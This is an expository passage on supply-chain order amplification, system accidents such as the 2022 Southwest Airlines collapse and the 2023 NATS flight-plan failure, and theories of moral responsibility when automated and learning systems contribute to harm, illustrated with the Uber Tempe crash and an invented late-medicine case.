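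Industry totals can also hide swings in individual firms' orders. Suppose two retailers each sell 100 cases a month. One orders 150 cases one month and 50 the next, while the other orders 50 and then 150. Each retailer's orders vary more than its sales, but their combined orders are 200 every month, so the industry appears steady.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, examined 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. About two-thirds ordered more variably than they sold. The average amplification was 15.8 per cent of the variability of demand and the median was 6.7 per cent, far below the 112 per cent that Chen and colleagues' formula gives with L = 2 and p = 5. The average was also a third lower from 1995 onward than in the first two decades of the data. But quarterly figures like these can miss swings that cancel out within three months.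 Small amplifications also build up because the ratios roughly multiply along a chain, so three firms that each add 15.8 per cent would together add about 55 per cent.

Firms can smooth production and still amplify swings in demand. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* compares how much production varies with an estimate of how much it would vary if changing output cost nothing. By this measure, manufacturers smoothed the production of 75 per cent of 162 car models by at least 5 per cent, but production still varied more than sales for 99 per cent of the models.

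Cachon and colleagues therefore refute the claim that every stage of every supply chain amplifies demand. They don't show that the effect is rare, because most firms amplify demand, and so do most industries once seasonal patterns are removed.

Amplification is not always wasteful. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm does best by letting its orders swing when stock problems are expensive and changing production is cheap. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja (2004) compared two ordering policies and found that the one with much steadier orders often cost the whole chain more. A manager who tried only to minimise the bullwhip effect could therefore spend more.

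### What a game can show about real networks

The Beer Game is good evidence that delays and local information are enough to produce large swings. The rules fix customer demand, so it can't explain the swings at the factory. The game is much weaker evidence about how large the swings are in any real network. Its firms sell one product along a single line and can't telephone one another, cancel orders or use other suppliers. Real firms can do these things, and can also plan for predictable peaks such as Christmas. But the game also leaves out promotions, full-lorry discounts and shortages, which can make real orders more erratic.

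Bray and Mendelson's data also show that the bullwhip effect does not always come from managers reacting in a hurry. They attribute 51 per cent of it to changes in demand that firms learned about less than a quarter in advance, but 30 per cent to changes that firms could foresee more than three quarters ahead, which is more warning than a player in the Beer Game ever has.

Researchers can test a software agent on the same 25 weeks of the game repeatedly, which is impossible in a real network. Because a firm can't rerun a year, its accounts can't show whether an ordering agent that did well is reliable or was lucky, and Long and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be expensive. Before giving such an agent authority to order, a firm could run it many times on the same past demand, with simulated suppliers whose deliveries depend on its orders, and look at the worst runs as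 well as the average.

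## Why some transport failures have no single cause

Orders in a supply chain can swing wildly even when every program works correctly, and transport can also fail when no part has broken. If a worn bearing stops a conveyor, an engineer can identify the bearing as the cause and replace it. The kettle missed its trailer because of how working parts affected one another, so a repair of that sort would not have helped. An investigator who looks only for a broken part may find none and blame whoever acted last.

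### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling are bound to have accidents that arise from those interactions. Interactions are complex when components affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time, stock or staff. Complex interactions make a small fault hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it spread before anyone has understood it. A university has many complex interactions, but its coupling is loose, so people have time to understand most mistakes before they spread.

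Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come with the design of the system, not because they happen often. He also argued that complex interactions require people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to obey central instructions immediately. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which met both of Perrow's conditions but had few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, the usual hierarchy ran routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes other habits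 of these organisations. They treat small irregularities as problems worth attention, give people overlapping duties so they can check one another, and are clear about who decides.

The evidence does not fully support either side. Perrow's claim is hard to refute because an organisation that has gone years without an accident could still have one next year. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and a navy can spend far more on training and spare staff than a parcel firm can. Overlapping duties and backup equipment also create new interactions.

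### Leveson's method

Perrow's conditions indicate which systems are prone to such accidents, but they don't tell a manager what to change. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a more practical approach called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure of control: the people, programs and rules that should have kept the system within safe limits did not. In outline, an investigator takes these steps:

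1. Name the loss, and the hazard, which is the state of the system that made the loss possible.
2. Map who or what controls what. For each controller, list the instructions it can give, the feedback it gets and its world model, which Leveson calls its process model.
3. Look for control actions that were missing, unsafe, mistimed, or wrongly prolonged or cut short.
4. Work out why each one seemed reasonable at the time.
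5. Change the controls or the feedback so that the hazard is less likely to return.

The method can find a problem even when no component has malfunctioned. At Überlingen, for example, it would identify the missing automatic feedback from the aircraft to the controller.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott hit Southwest Airlines' network on 21 December 2022. The airline cancelled 16,700 flights before resuming its full schedule on 30 December, according to testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2024). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Southwest Airlines* (2023) reports that more than two million passengers were stranded. Other airlines operated during the same storm and recovered sooner.

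Most of what is known about the causes comes from two interested parties, Southwest and its pilots' union. The U.S. Department of Transportation fined the airline $140 million, but the fine was for slow refunds, late flight notices and poor customer service. When the department announced the settlement, it said it had closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding.

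Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the company's account in his written testimony to the Senate, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). He said extreme cold overwhelmed de-icing and ground equipment at Denver and Chicago Midway, the airline's two largest stations. Southwest cancelled almost every flight at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and at Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its flight crews start and end their assignments, which generally last three days, at those two airports.

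For example, a crew might be due to leave Denver on Thursday morning and fly four flights a day through Saturday. If snow keeps the crew in Denver and it can't catch up with its schedule, all twelve flights need another crew, even though most of them start from cities where it isn't snowing.

The hazard, in Leveson's terms, was that crews and aircraft were in different places and nobody had a current record of where the crews were. The main controllers were these:

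| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it relied on | Gap in its world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Winter equipment, and the order of software upgrades | Earlier breakdowns and staff warnings | How quickly crew schedules could fall apart |
| Network Operations Control | Cancellations and aircraft routes | Reports from airports and Crew Scheduling | Which crews could reach which aircraft |
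| Crew Scheduling | Crews' assignments | Notices of cancellations, and calls from crews | Where many of the crews were |
| Crew software | Proposals for new assignments | The schedules that staff had updated | Every change that staff had not yet entered |

Two separate programs did the replanning. Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, testified at the same hearing that one program rearranged aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews, while another assigned pilots and flight attendants. He said their plans could contradict each other during the storm (Murray, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

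Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well ahead of time. But as communication between the control room, the airports and Crew Scheduling deteriorated, it cancelled more and more flights shortly before departure. Each late cancellation changed a crew's schedule, and schedulers could not enter the changes fast enough. According to Watterson, the crew software was still running but could not reassign crews whose schedules were out of date. Crews tried to phone in, and Murray says some waited on hold for hours. The lists of who was where became unreliable, so schedulers tracked crews and matched them to aircraft by hand.

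Such a backlog can outlast the storm. Suppose schedulers can repair 100 broken assignments an hour while cancellations break 120. After ten hours they are 200 behind, which is two hours' work. By the time they reach a crew, its record is two hours old. If the crew has since moved or reached its legal limit on working hours, the new assignment fails too and the airline cancels another flight.

All four of Leveson's types of control failure appear in the documents:

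| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing | Crew Scheduling did not update many assignments in time |
| Unsafe | The aircraft program produced recovery plans that did not fit the available crews |
| Mistimed | Southwest cancelled flights shortly before departure instead of in advance |
| Wrongly prolonged | It went on cancelling flight by flight until 26 December, although Crew Scheduling was overwhelmed by the 24th |

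The last entry is the easiest to criticise with hindsight, but a manager who expected to catch up by Christmas morning had a good reason not to cancel thousands of flights on Christmas Eve.

On 26 December Southwest stopped trying to catch up and cut its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 departures a day to about 1,500, according to a summary by Southwest Airlines (2023). It flew the reduced schedule from the 27th to the 29th. In the invented example, cutting new breakages from 120 to 40 an hour would clear the backlog of 200 in under three and a half hours. The real recovery was less smooth. Murray argues that the mass cancellation broke still more crews' schedules, and counts 517 flights without passengers during the collapse. But the full schedule ran smoothly on the 30th, weeks before the software upgrade, which is good evidence that the volume of changes was sustaining the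 collapse.

It is less clear whether the software counts as a broken part. Murray notes that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble. In hearing extracts published by U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell (2023), Watterson said the software "had a particular fault" and that a fix would go live the next day. The upgrade let schedulers work through a large backlog of broken assignments, so the fault was more like a missing function than a malfunction.

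The role of the route network is also disputed. Southwest flies mainly from point to point, so its aircraft and crews pass through several cities instead of returning regularly to a hub, where spare crews are easier to find. Cantwell suggested that this made recovery harder. The company and the union both defended the network, although they disagreed about much else. Nobody at the hearing presented a comparison that could separate the effect of the network from that of the scheduling process.

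### One flight plan and two identical systems

The failure of British flight planning on 28 August 2023 took about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened at NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control:

1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, a navigation point with the code DVL.
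2. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added further points to the route. One was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. The NATS program found where the flight would enter British airspace and looked for an exit point that was also in the original plan. It rejected two points that Eurocontrol had added, then accepted DVL, which in the original plan meant Devil's Lake.
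4. The flight now appeared to leave Britain before entering it. The program shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down as well.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, and 700 to 800 arrive in a typical busy hour. Restarting the program did not help because the message system that fed it deleted a plan only after the program had processed it successfully, so it sent the same plan again each time the program reconnected. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and to 30 by 13:00. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

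This case is much closer than Southwest's to a broken part. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the requirement when writing the program. According to an addendum to the review, the original 2018 version had another check that would have sent the plan to a person and kept the program running. That check was absent after the supplier rewrote the software in 2021. Engineers ended the fault by moving one message out of a queue, whereas Southwest had to cut well over half of its flights.

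Even so, the missing code does not explain the scale of the disruption. The program had processed more than 15 million plans, none of which had this combination of route and codes. One rejected plan became a national problem because the backup was identical and the message system kept resending the plan.

A backup protects well only against faults that it doesn't share. If each of two machines breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both will be down on one day in a million. But if both contain the same software error, an input that stops one will stop the other. NATS and its supplier told the review that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, which it could cover.

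The recovery is relevant to the debate about high-reliability organisations. The supplier knew how the two systems connected, but NATS's engineers followed a procedure that brought in each level of expertise in turn. One engineer, on call at home because it was a public holiday, needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The supplier joined at 12:39, and automatic processing resumed 108 minutes later, at 14:27. At the same pace, a call to the supplier at 08:45 would have restored the system by 10:33, before the restrictions began. That estimate is optimistic because the engineers' earlier work had helped the supplier rule out several causes.

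NATS received no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure. Shutting down was a safe response to data that made no sense, but it also stopped the traffic. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the software changes, largely because it judged them unlikely to endanger aircraft. The reviewers recommended that the authority also give enough weight to lost capacity.

### When "the system failed" hides a choice

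"The system failed" is a useful summary when someone can spell out the interactions behind it and name a change that would interrupt them. It becomes an evasion when a person with authority had a workable alternative, had enough information to see the danger, and could have made a difference. (Whether that person deserves blame is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

Southwest's upgrade programme comes close to meeting that test. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Watterson said the airline had modernised its maintenance systems first, then its ground operations, and was at an earlier stage with its crew systems. He accepted that the union had warned the company about some of the problems. Murray points to October 2021, when storms in Florida left the airline unable to manage its crews and it cancelled over 2,200 flights. The software fix was due to go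 live six weeks after the schedule resumed, which suggests that it could have been ready before the December 2022 storm.

Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, rejected the view that underinvestment in crew-scheduling technology caused the collapse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Southwest Airlines announces improvements after disastrous 2022 holiday season*. Watterson called weak winter operations the root cause. The company is right that the software upgrade could not have prevented the first cancellations, because it would not have helped de-ice aircraft in Denver. But the upgrade might well have kept the cancellations from spreading for another week. Murray's complaint about the $430 million dividend that Southwest announced two weeks before the storm is weaker evidence, because the dividend shows that the company had money but does not show that spending more would have brought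 the right upgrade sooner.

NATS made identifiable choices too, though with better reasons. Writing different software for the backup would have been expensive, and neither NATS nor its supplier knew of another air traffic organisation that did so for flight plans. A cheaper option was to avoid sending the backup any flight plan that had stopped the main system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS replied that the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest response. The reviewers still held that the design should have isolated the plan.

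The decision to have specialist engineers on call at home is easier to defend. NATS estimated that keeping them on site at all times would cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. Even if this had prevented the entire loss, it would pay for itself only if a comparable failure happened at least once every four to nine years. As a compromise, the reviewers suggested keeping specialists on site during the busy summer months.

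Kroll and colleagues offer a list of such organisational weaknesses, which they call "unlearned lessons" and apply to organisations that develop and use AI. They drew it from well-known disasters. The two transport failures fit some entries better than others:

| Weakness | An example from Kroll and colleagues | Evidence from Southwest or NATS |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | The Challenger space shuttle | Southwest underestimated how badly a storm could disrupt its crews |
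| Harmful incentives | The Boeing 737 MAX | Disputed: the union cites the dividend |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | None clear |
| No room for bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Weak: Southwest heard some warnings but did not fix the problem in time |
| Assuming that safe components make a safe system | Chernobyl | Strong: NATS's message system and flight-plan program each followed their design |
| Pushing responsibility down to operators | Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 | The union says a Southwest memo blamed pilots' sick calls and fatigue |

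The list gives investigators useful questions but is a poor way to predict failures. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are widespread in the technology industry, and they do not compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not. Their strongest point is that an AI model's high test scores are weak evidence that the system using it is safe. A logistics firm could replace its crew-assignment program with a far more capable one and still get useless assignments if its records of crew locations were six hours old.

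They also argue that letting staff raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on them. Southwest has since set thresholds that alert managers when its operation is deteriorating, which would address the delay before 26 December if managers cut flights when the airline crosses one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the fine because the airline had invested $112.4 million in its control centre, including tools for getting aircraft and crews back into place. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, up from sixth, and third for completing its flights, up from eighth. Those rankings mostly reflect ordinary days. The union has asked for full-scale simulations, and one that closed Denver and Midway together would test more directly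 whether the airline can now keep track of its crews.

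## Moral responsibility when many components contribute

Explaining how a failure happened does not settle whether anyone deserves blame for it. The question hardly arose with the late kettle, because the delay did little harm. In a more serious version, also invented, the 35-litre box that misses the 19:30 trailer contains epilepsy medicine. The patient takes her last tablet on Tuesday night, then has a seizure and breaks her hip on Wednesday evening, before the parcel arrives on Thursday at 11:15.

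The shift goes exactly as before, but the background is different:

- The retailer started selling medicines last year, and its operations director approved using the existing warehouse software for them.
- None of the programs can tell an urgent parcel from a toaster.
- The labour-balancing program now learns. It tries out different staff moves and repeats those that shorten the queues.
- In the spring, a company pharmacist warned the director that a late parcel could leave a patient without medicine. The director put off adding an "urgent" label until the following year.
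- Nobody on the shift knew what was in the box.

### Cause, blame and prevention

The question of who was responsible for the seizure can mean who helped to cause it, who deserves blame for it, or who has a duty to prevent another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these three meanings and a fourth, legal liability, which the next section covers.

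Porter and colleagues set a low standard for being a cause, counting anything that is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. A choice can meet this standard even if changing it alone would not have changed the result. Suppose two packers each used a 60-litre box instead of a 40-litre one, leaving only five litres on the trailer for a 35-litre parcel of medicine. If either had used the smaller box, 25 litres would have been free, which is still too little. Each packer could therefore claim that her choice changed nothing. But one oversized box was enough to keep the medicine off the trailer, so both choices were causes.

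Blame requires more than causation. The trailer's size was a cause of the seizure, but a trailer cannot deserve blame. The packer acted voluntarily, but she deserves little or no blame because she followed the procedure and could not have known that a patient's health depended on ten litres of space.

Someone who did not cause a delay can still have a duty to prevent the next one. For example, a warehouse manager who starts work on Thursday morning and learns about a delay on Tuesday has to protect urgent parcels from another delay, although she had no part in the first.

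### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a result in many ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) discusses the problem in government, and his *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies the idea to disasters such as oil spills and bank failures.

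Thompson argues that both of the usual responses are unfair. Blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm. Blaming only the organisation either condemns all its members equally or excuses them all. He thinks that investigators can identify more responsible individuals than they usually do, provided they don't accept weak excuses:

| Excuse | Thompson's answer | The operations director |
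|---|---|---|
| "Someone else would have done it" | If this excuses one person, it excuses every possible replacement too, and nobody is responsible | Her deputy might also have postponed the label, but that does not clear her |
| "I didn't know" | Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. It is enough that she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely | She knew nothing about this box, but the pharmacist had told her what a late one could do |
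| "I had no choice" | This usually means that every option was unattractive, so one should ask which were realistic | She could not pay for every software change, but coloured stickers would have cost very little |

Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has given every individual a fair share of blame, the harm an organisation has done can seem far greater than all the shares together. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to find such shortfalls. Blame also probably does not have to add up to the size of the harm, since the director's decision was just as careless on all the evenings when the medicine arrived on time.

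Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for an organisation's design. They would look for structural weaknesses and either correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone would know whom to blame if they failed to act. They would need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the people who know most about an organisation often have friends inside it. In the warehouse, a medicines officer with the power to stop a program from handling urgent parcels could fill this role. Thompson admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

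Looking for someone to blame can also make prevention harder. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) favours a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear. If the firm punished the packer, other packers would stop mentioning that the recommended boxes are awkward. Thompson, however, thinks the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 made its report a poorer guide for later officials by choosing not to blame individuals. The commission made that choice partly because its co-chairs feared that naming individuals would destroy its credibility. The two positions are compatible if the firm protects people who report honest mistakes but still examines why a director ignored a warning.

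### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson assumes that somebody in the organisation could have known what was likely to go wrong. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can undermine this assumption.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody programmed that wait. The lift had changed its own settings by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and favours those that work well. Such a program has to try some actions that turn out badly, so Matthias regards its errors as part of how it learns rather than as defects. His argument can be set out in four steps:

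1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can lack this control and knowledge.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either. (Matthias leaves this step implicit.)
4. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

The first step is plausible only if it does not demand too much knowledge. On Thompson's standard, the lift's maker need only have foreseen that very long waits were likely, not that one would occur on the 34th floor. Matthias would reject this standard because he argues that a statistical fact, such as how often lifts perform well, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But statistics are a good reason to take precautions. Warehouse managers who expect one parcel in a thousand to be late know that some patients will eventually go without medicine,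 even though they can't say which ones.

The makers of a learning machine still control the limits on what it does. An engineer can't predict every choice the lift will make, but she can require it to answer any call within five minutes, whatever it has learned. Similarly, the warehouse could let the labour-balancing program experiment with staff moves except in the hour before a departure.

The people who decided to use the machine also controlled that decision. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of some tasks, but warehouse supervisors moved packers around long before a program did it. The director could have chosen not to use the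 program for medicines.

The third step has critics too. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes proposals to treat machines as "quasi-responsible", so that holding them responsible would serve some of the same social purposes as blaming people. It also cites evidence that people blame programs that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges, though this doesn't establish that the programs deserve blame. Opponents reply that punishing something that can't suffer is pointless, and Porter and colleagues add that AI systems do not act voluntarily. Lima and colleagues worry that a program that gives reasons for its decisions may look blameworthy and draw attention away from the company that built it.

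Other philosophers accept that nobody is to blame for some harms but deny that this is a new problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a version of this reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept such cases with AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI, which nobody has settled in the way that engineers have for bridges.

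The objections narrow Matthias's responsibility gap but don't close it. Someone can deserve blame for using a learning machine carelessly or for setting its limits badly. But Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame if everyone took proper care and the machine still did something harmful that nobody could have expected. The harm in the medicine case could have been expected, because the pharmacist had described the danger months earlier.

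### Four kinds of gap

Matthias's argument is about blame, but people can fail to take responsibility in other ways too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, illustrated here with the medicine parcel:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Every person who contributed has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The supervisor can't tell the packer's colleagues why the program moved her |
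| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain and justify its conduct to citizens or their representatives | A health service uses the retailer to deliver prescriptions, and the software supplier won't reveal how the program works |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Engineers think only about queue lengths and regard patients as somebody else's concern |

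These gaps can occur without learning programs. A large bureaucracy can produce them by dividing the work so finely that nobody understands the whole. Learning programs make the gaps worse because even their designers may be unable to explain a particular choice.

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If the retailer dismissed the director and compensated the patient, it would deal with blame, but the supervisor still couldn't explain the packer's move. If engineers made the program fully explainable, the firm might still have nobody whose job was to think about patients. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical tool or legal rule will be enough.

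Santoni de Sio and Mecacci care about culpability partly for practical reasons. People who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They also cite the philosopher John Danaher's concern that people who can't find a proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to a failure is the most likely to be wrongly blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by design.

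The shift supervisor in the medicine case is an obvious candidate for blame. He had the right to cancel the packer's move and failed to use it, as the company could point out, but he lacked the time and information to use it well.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, identifies the car as a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over in an emergency. The case is a harder test of Elish's idea because the operator had much more control than the supervisor did.

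Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Ryan and colleagues explain that the system kept changing its classification of her and lost the information about her path each time. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one. The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

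Several other people and organisations contributed. The following table combines the board's findings with Ryan and colleagues' analysis of the legal outcome:

| Contribution | Whose it was | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Not watching the road | The operator | She pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Software that could not reliably recognise Herzberg | Uber | No court tested its liability |
| Switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Uber | No court tested its liability |
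| Little monitoring of whether operators paid attention | Uber | No court tested its liability |
| Poor risk assessment and a weak safety culture | Uber | No court tested its liability |
| Weak state and federal oversight of test cars | Regulators | None |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk | Herzberg | None |

Fortune (2019) reports, citing documents that the board released, that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Pedestrians often cross roads where they shouldn't, so where Herzberg crossed is a poor excuse for the company. In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled a civil case with her family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable for such accidents.

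The operator does not fit Elish's description perfectly. She could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her main task. The road was dry and had street lighting, so an attentive driver would probably have had a chance to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least slow down. It was reasonable to give the operator some of the blame.

But Uber had made the operator's task harder and her mistakes more dangerous. It asked her to watch a system that usually needed no help, which people are known to do badly, and did little to check that she was watching. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. Ryan and colleagues say that Uber underestimated how much operators come to trust such a system and stop paying attention. An earlier warning from the car might have made up for her lapse. Transport Topics reports that the board listed six probable and contributing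 causes, including the operator's inattention and poor oversight of operators.

The strongest evidence for a moral crumple zone is therefore that the only criminal conviction went to the person nearest the accident, while no court examined the company's decisions. The prosecutors may still have treated her fairly, because a criminal case needs a specific offence and enough evidence, and Uber may have done wrong without committing a crime. But the verdict is a poor guide to how much blame each party deserves.

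### Designing for meaningful human control

One proposed remedy is to design systems so that someone can properly answer for what they do. This is the aim of "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, explains its two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people it serves.
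- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts responsibility for them.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A learning program could move packers all evening without approval, as long as it gave proper weight to urgent parcels and someone understood the risks.

The labour-balancing program fails the tracking condition because it responds to queue length, not to a patient's need for medicine. The tracing condition also fails, because the director knew about the danger to patients but didn't understand what the program was learning, while the engineers understood the program but had never heard about the medicines. Under this approach, the director and the engineers share responsibility for not combining what they knew.

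Longo reports that some scholars consider the two conditions incomplete unless people can also challenge the system. In the warehouse, the pharmacist would need a way to have someone with the power to act consider her warning. Longo worries that organisations may turn a moral principle into logs and checklists that demonstrate control only on paper. Tracing is particularly easy to abuse, because a firm could create a moral crumple zone in advance by training the shift supervisor and having him sign a form accepting responsibility. To avoid this, the firm would have to match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority, as Longo recommends.

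The concept of meaningful human control is more useful before an accident than after one, because engineers can use it to work out what to build. If they fail to build it, someone still has to decide how much each person is to blame.

### Responsibility without fault

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a more radical solution in 2016. He observed that people and programs can together cause serious harm through actions that are each morally neutral. He argued that everyone and everything in the network that causally contributed to such harm should by default be held fully responsible, whatever their intentions, though this default can be overridden. He called this "faultless responsibility" and based it partly on strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for harm without having been at fault.

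He also borrowed from neural network training, in which an error in the output leads to corrections throughout the network. After the seizure, the packer, the picker, the supervisor, the director and the software supplier would all be responsible by default, and each would have a reason to change something. The packer might start reporting awkward box recommendations, and the supplier might add departure times.

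The proposal is attractive for preventing future harm because it doesn't require an investigator to find a culprit first. As an account of blame, it conflicts with Matthias's first step, that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what machines do when those people could not have had enough control. Telling the packer that she is fully responsible for a broken hip would be cruel, and false if "responsible" means blameworthy. Floridi's defenders can reply that faultless responsibility is not blame, but that leaves open who deserves blame.

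Thompson's warning about collective guilt also applies here. He argues that if everyone is responsible for a problem, no one is likely to do anything about it. Floridi's approach would work best if each contributor could see what to change, but a picker who did his job perfectly rarely can.

### Holding the company responsible

Blaming the company may seem simpler. On Peter French's account of corporate decisions, the director's approval of the software was the company's own decision because her post gave her the power to make it. The company can also compensate the patient and change the software, which no packer can do. In *When no one is responsible*, Karimova and LeMay (2026) argue that many failures for which people blame individual leaders are structural. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

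Whether a company can be a moral agent is disputed, but Thompson points out that a government can fine a company, and the public can condemn it, without settling that question.

He objects to blaming only the company. Individuals bear the consequences anyway, because packers may lose their bonuses or even their jobs over a fine, while the director who ignored the warning keeps hers. Individuals also have to carry out any reforms. Porter and colleagues similarly hold that an institution's moral agency ultimately comes down to that of its members. In the medicine case, it makes sense to hold the company responsible for compensation and the director responsible for her decision.

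### Co-agency

In their account of co-agency, Kropp and Renner treat action as something that people and machines produce together. They therefore argue that it is ineffective to assign responsibility to separate components or to fix its division in advance, because each component's abilities depend on the others. Their example is a wristband that warns a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder when his stress is rising. The boy, his parents, his therapists and the device all influence his behaviour, and none of them controls the whole treatment.

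They warn that each person may assume someone else is taking responsibility, and they offer seven guidelines to counter this. For example, designers should keep systems open to revision and keep checking the models behind them, and users should remain able to work without the technology. In the warehouse, supervisors could practise allocating packers themselves, and engineers could review the program each time the retailer introduced a new kind of product. Such a review would probably have caught the problem with medicines.

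Kropp and Renner also hold that the decisive moment is the organisation's decision to introduce AI, since AI never authorises its own introduction. This fits the medicine case well, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that responsibility can't belong to separate actors. If identifiable people made the decisive choice, they can at least answer for that choice. Kropp and Renner say they don't offer a definitive way to divide responsibility, so their account is more useful for running a therapy or a warehouse than for telling an injured patient who was at fault.

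### Who is responsible for the late medicine?

Applied to the medicine case, these approaches differ most over the staff on the shift:

| Approach | The director | The packer and the supervisor | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Most of the blame, because she ignored a warning | Little or none | Can be fined, and should appoint someone to oversee its design |
| Meaningful human control | Responsible, with the engineers, for a system that ignored patients' needs | Responsible only for what they understood and could change | Has to redesign the system |
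| Floridi | Fully responsible by default | Fully responsible by default | Fully responsible by default |
| Corporate responsibility | Acted on the company's behalf | Not responsible as individuals | Responsible |
| Kropp and Renner | Took part in the decisive choice | Share responsibility, with no fixed portion | Made the decisive choice |

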